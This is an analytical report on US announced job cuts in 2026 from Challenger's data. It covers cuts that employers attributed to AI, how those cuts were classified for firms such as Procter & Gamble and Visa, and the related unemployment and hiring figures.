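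AI was still the most-cited reason for job cuts that year at the end of September, but market and economic conditions had probably overtaken it by the end of November. Employers attributed 105,335 cuts to those conditions through August and another 25,107 in November. About 12,000 more in September and October combined would have put them ahead of AI, and economic conditions were the top reason in both months.

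International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) gives the same AI figures as Human Resources Director for November and for the year. The figure for the year, 142,393, also fits Challenger's earlier count of 71,825 AI-attributed cuts from 2023 to 2025, since the two add up to the 214,218 that CFi.CN reports for the period since 2023.

Cuts attributed to AI rose 160 percent over 2025 on the published figures, but the size of the increase depends on how Challenger classified Amazon's cuts. The AI total for January 2026 is too small to include Amazon's 16,000 cuts, so the firm must have put them under another reason, probably restructuring. Andy Challenger said they seemed to have more to do with overhiring and management layers than with technology. But the firm had probably put Amazon's October 2025 cuts under AI. If it had treated both rounds as restructuring,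 the AI total for 2025 could be as low as 24,694, and the 2026 total would be nearly six times that.

The increase is smaller when every technology category is counted. The 2025 total was 74,913 with the "possibly AI" cuts included. That category had only 12 cuts by August 2026, and the automation category had 1,353. Adding both to the AI total through November gives 143,758, an increase of 92 percent.

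Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) explains how the firm decides where a cut belongs, using two examples:

- The payments company Visa announced a 7 percent reduction and linked it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. Challenger listed the cuts under AI.
- Montefiore, a hospital system in New York, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting software from a company that advertises AI tools. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, and hospital leaders called that misleading. Challenger listed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

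Challenger relies on the employer's stated reason for job cuts, even when a union gives a different one. It attributes Visa's cuts to AI, although the company was predicting how work would change.

Part of the rise may reflect companies' greater willingness to cite AI. Andy Challenger said in the July report that employers had gone from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it". He thought naming AI could please investors but drive away staff and applicants, and that new regulations would make companies more careful again. The published tables do not distinguish a change in wording from an increase in cuts caused by AI.

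Because AI-attributed cuts grew, the total also understates how far other cuts fell. Excluding government cuts and those attributed to AI, employers announced about 526,000 cuts through November 2026, down 35 percent from about 808,000 a year earlier.

### Procter & Gamble, Allstate and the spread beyond technology

In early August, Andy Challenger said that AI-related cuts had been "limited outside of the Tech sector". The year's largest announcements of AI-related cuts had come from technology companies, including Block, Snap and Atlassian. But the chemical company Dow cited AI and automation in January, when it accounted for most of its industry's 4,701 cuts, and AI was still the main reason for cuts at chemical companies in April, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Financial technology companies also attributed most of their 5,731 cuts in May to AI.

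In November, by contrast, technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts, so at least 14,043 of the month's 20,992 AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Insurers announced 5,711, breaking their industry's record of 5,459, set in November 2008. The insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts.

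Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, probably announced the largest single plan. It intends to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. From January to July, announced cuts averaged about 2,600 a month in consumer products and about 1,200 in Ohio. Both figures were roughly 14,000 higher in November, which suggests that Challenger counted about 14,000 cuts for Procter & Gamble.

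Challenger most likely attributed the whole 14,000-job plan to AI. Apart from that plan, technology companies, insurers and the remaining consumer products companies announced about 15,000 cuts. Even if all of those had cited AI, they would fall more than 5,000 short of November's AI-attributed total. The plan would make up two thirds of that total. AI-attributed cuts have therefore spread to older industries, but so far at only a small number of employers.

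Challenger records all 14,000 cuts in November 2026, although the company would eliminate only about 3,400 positions a year if it spread them evenly through the end of 2030. A note in Challenger's recent tables says that employers announce some reductions "as a range or over multiple years" and that the firm records the announced figure, but the note does not say which end of a range it uses. The choice matters for this plan because a 30 percent cut is one and a half times as large as a 20 percent cut.

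Procter & Gamble had already announced cuts in August, when Ohio's count rose to 8,743. Challenger appears from its tables to have recorded about 7,000 cuts for the company. That is about twice the 3,462 cuts that all employers attributed to AI that month, so Challenger must have listed most of them under another reason. It is unclear whether the November plan includes any of the August jobs. If it does, Challenger may have counted them twice, as it probably did with UPS in 2025.

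### Unemployment, jobless claims and hiring in 2026

The unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in October 2026, Inland News Today reported, down from 4.5 percent in November 2025. Initial claims for unemployment insurance were 197,000 in the week to 26 September, the third week in a row below 200,000 and close to the lowest level since 1969, according to 李. A week earlier, 1.7 million people were continuing to receive benefits, the fewest since April 2023.

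The official layoff estimate for January, about 1.6 million, showed no surge either, although the Challenger count for that month was the highest of 2026.

Announced cuts fell much faster than the official measures. The headline of CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) matches the 39 percent fall in Challenger's count through September, but that count covers announced cuts rather than actual layoffs. Initial claims in late September were only about 10 percent below Bloomberg's estimate for late October 2025. Challenger's total overstates the decline in layoffs in 2026, as it overstated the rise in 2025.

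Hiring plans recovered in 2026, mostly because employers announced more seasonal jobs. Through November, employers announced plans to hire 678,188 people, 36 percent more than in the same months of 2025. About 487,400 of these jobs were seasonal, up from 372,520. Non-seasonal hiring plans rose from 124,631 to about 190,800, still below the 203,801 of 2023.

In September, employers announced 90,787 planned hires, the fewest for any September since 2011. Andy Challenger said companies were waiting because of energy costs, the war in Iran and higher interest rates. But many seasonal announcements came later than usual. Employers announced about 445,000 planned hires in October, which brought the total for the two months to 34 percent above the same months of 2025.

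These figures offer little evidence that the 2025 total was the start of a wave of layoffs. The economist Jared Bernstein had expected unemployment to rise by a few tenths of a percentage point, but it fell. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in three years. Stephen Stanley, an economist at the bank Santander, said an overheating labor market was a new risk the Fed was watching, though he thought it was still a long way off.

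Employers attributed far more cuts to AI in 2026 than in 2025, which gives more support to those who expected a wave of cuts blamed on it. But 142,393 cuts equal only 0.7 percent of the roughly 19.5 million layoffs and discharges in the first eleven months of 2025, and many of the cuts will take years or may never happen.

Finding work was not easy, even though layoffs were few. In a September survey by the Conference Board, a business research group, the share of consumers who called jobs plentiful was the lowest since February 2021, and the share who said jobs were hard to get was the highest in more than five and a half years.
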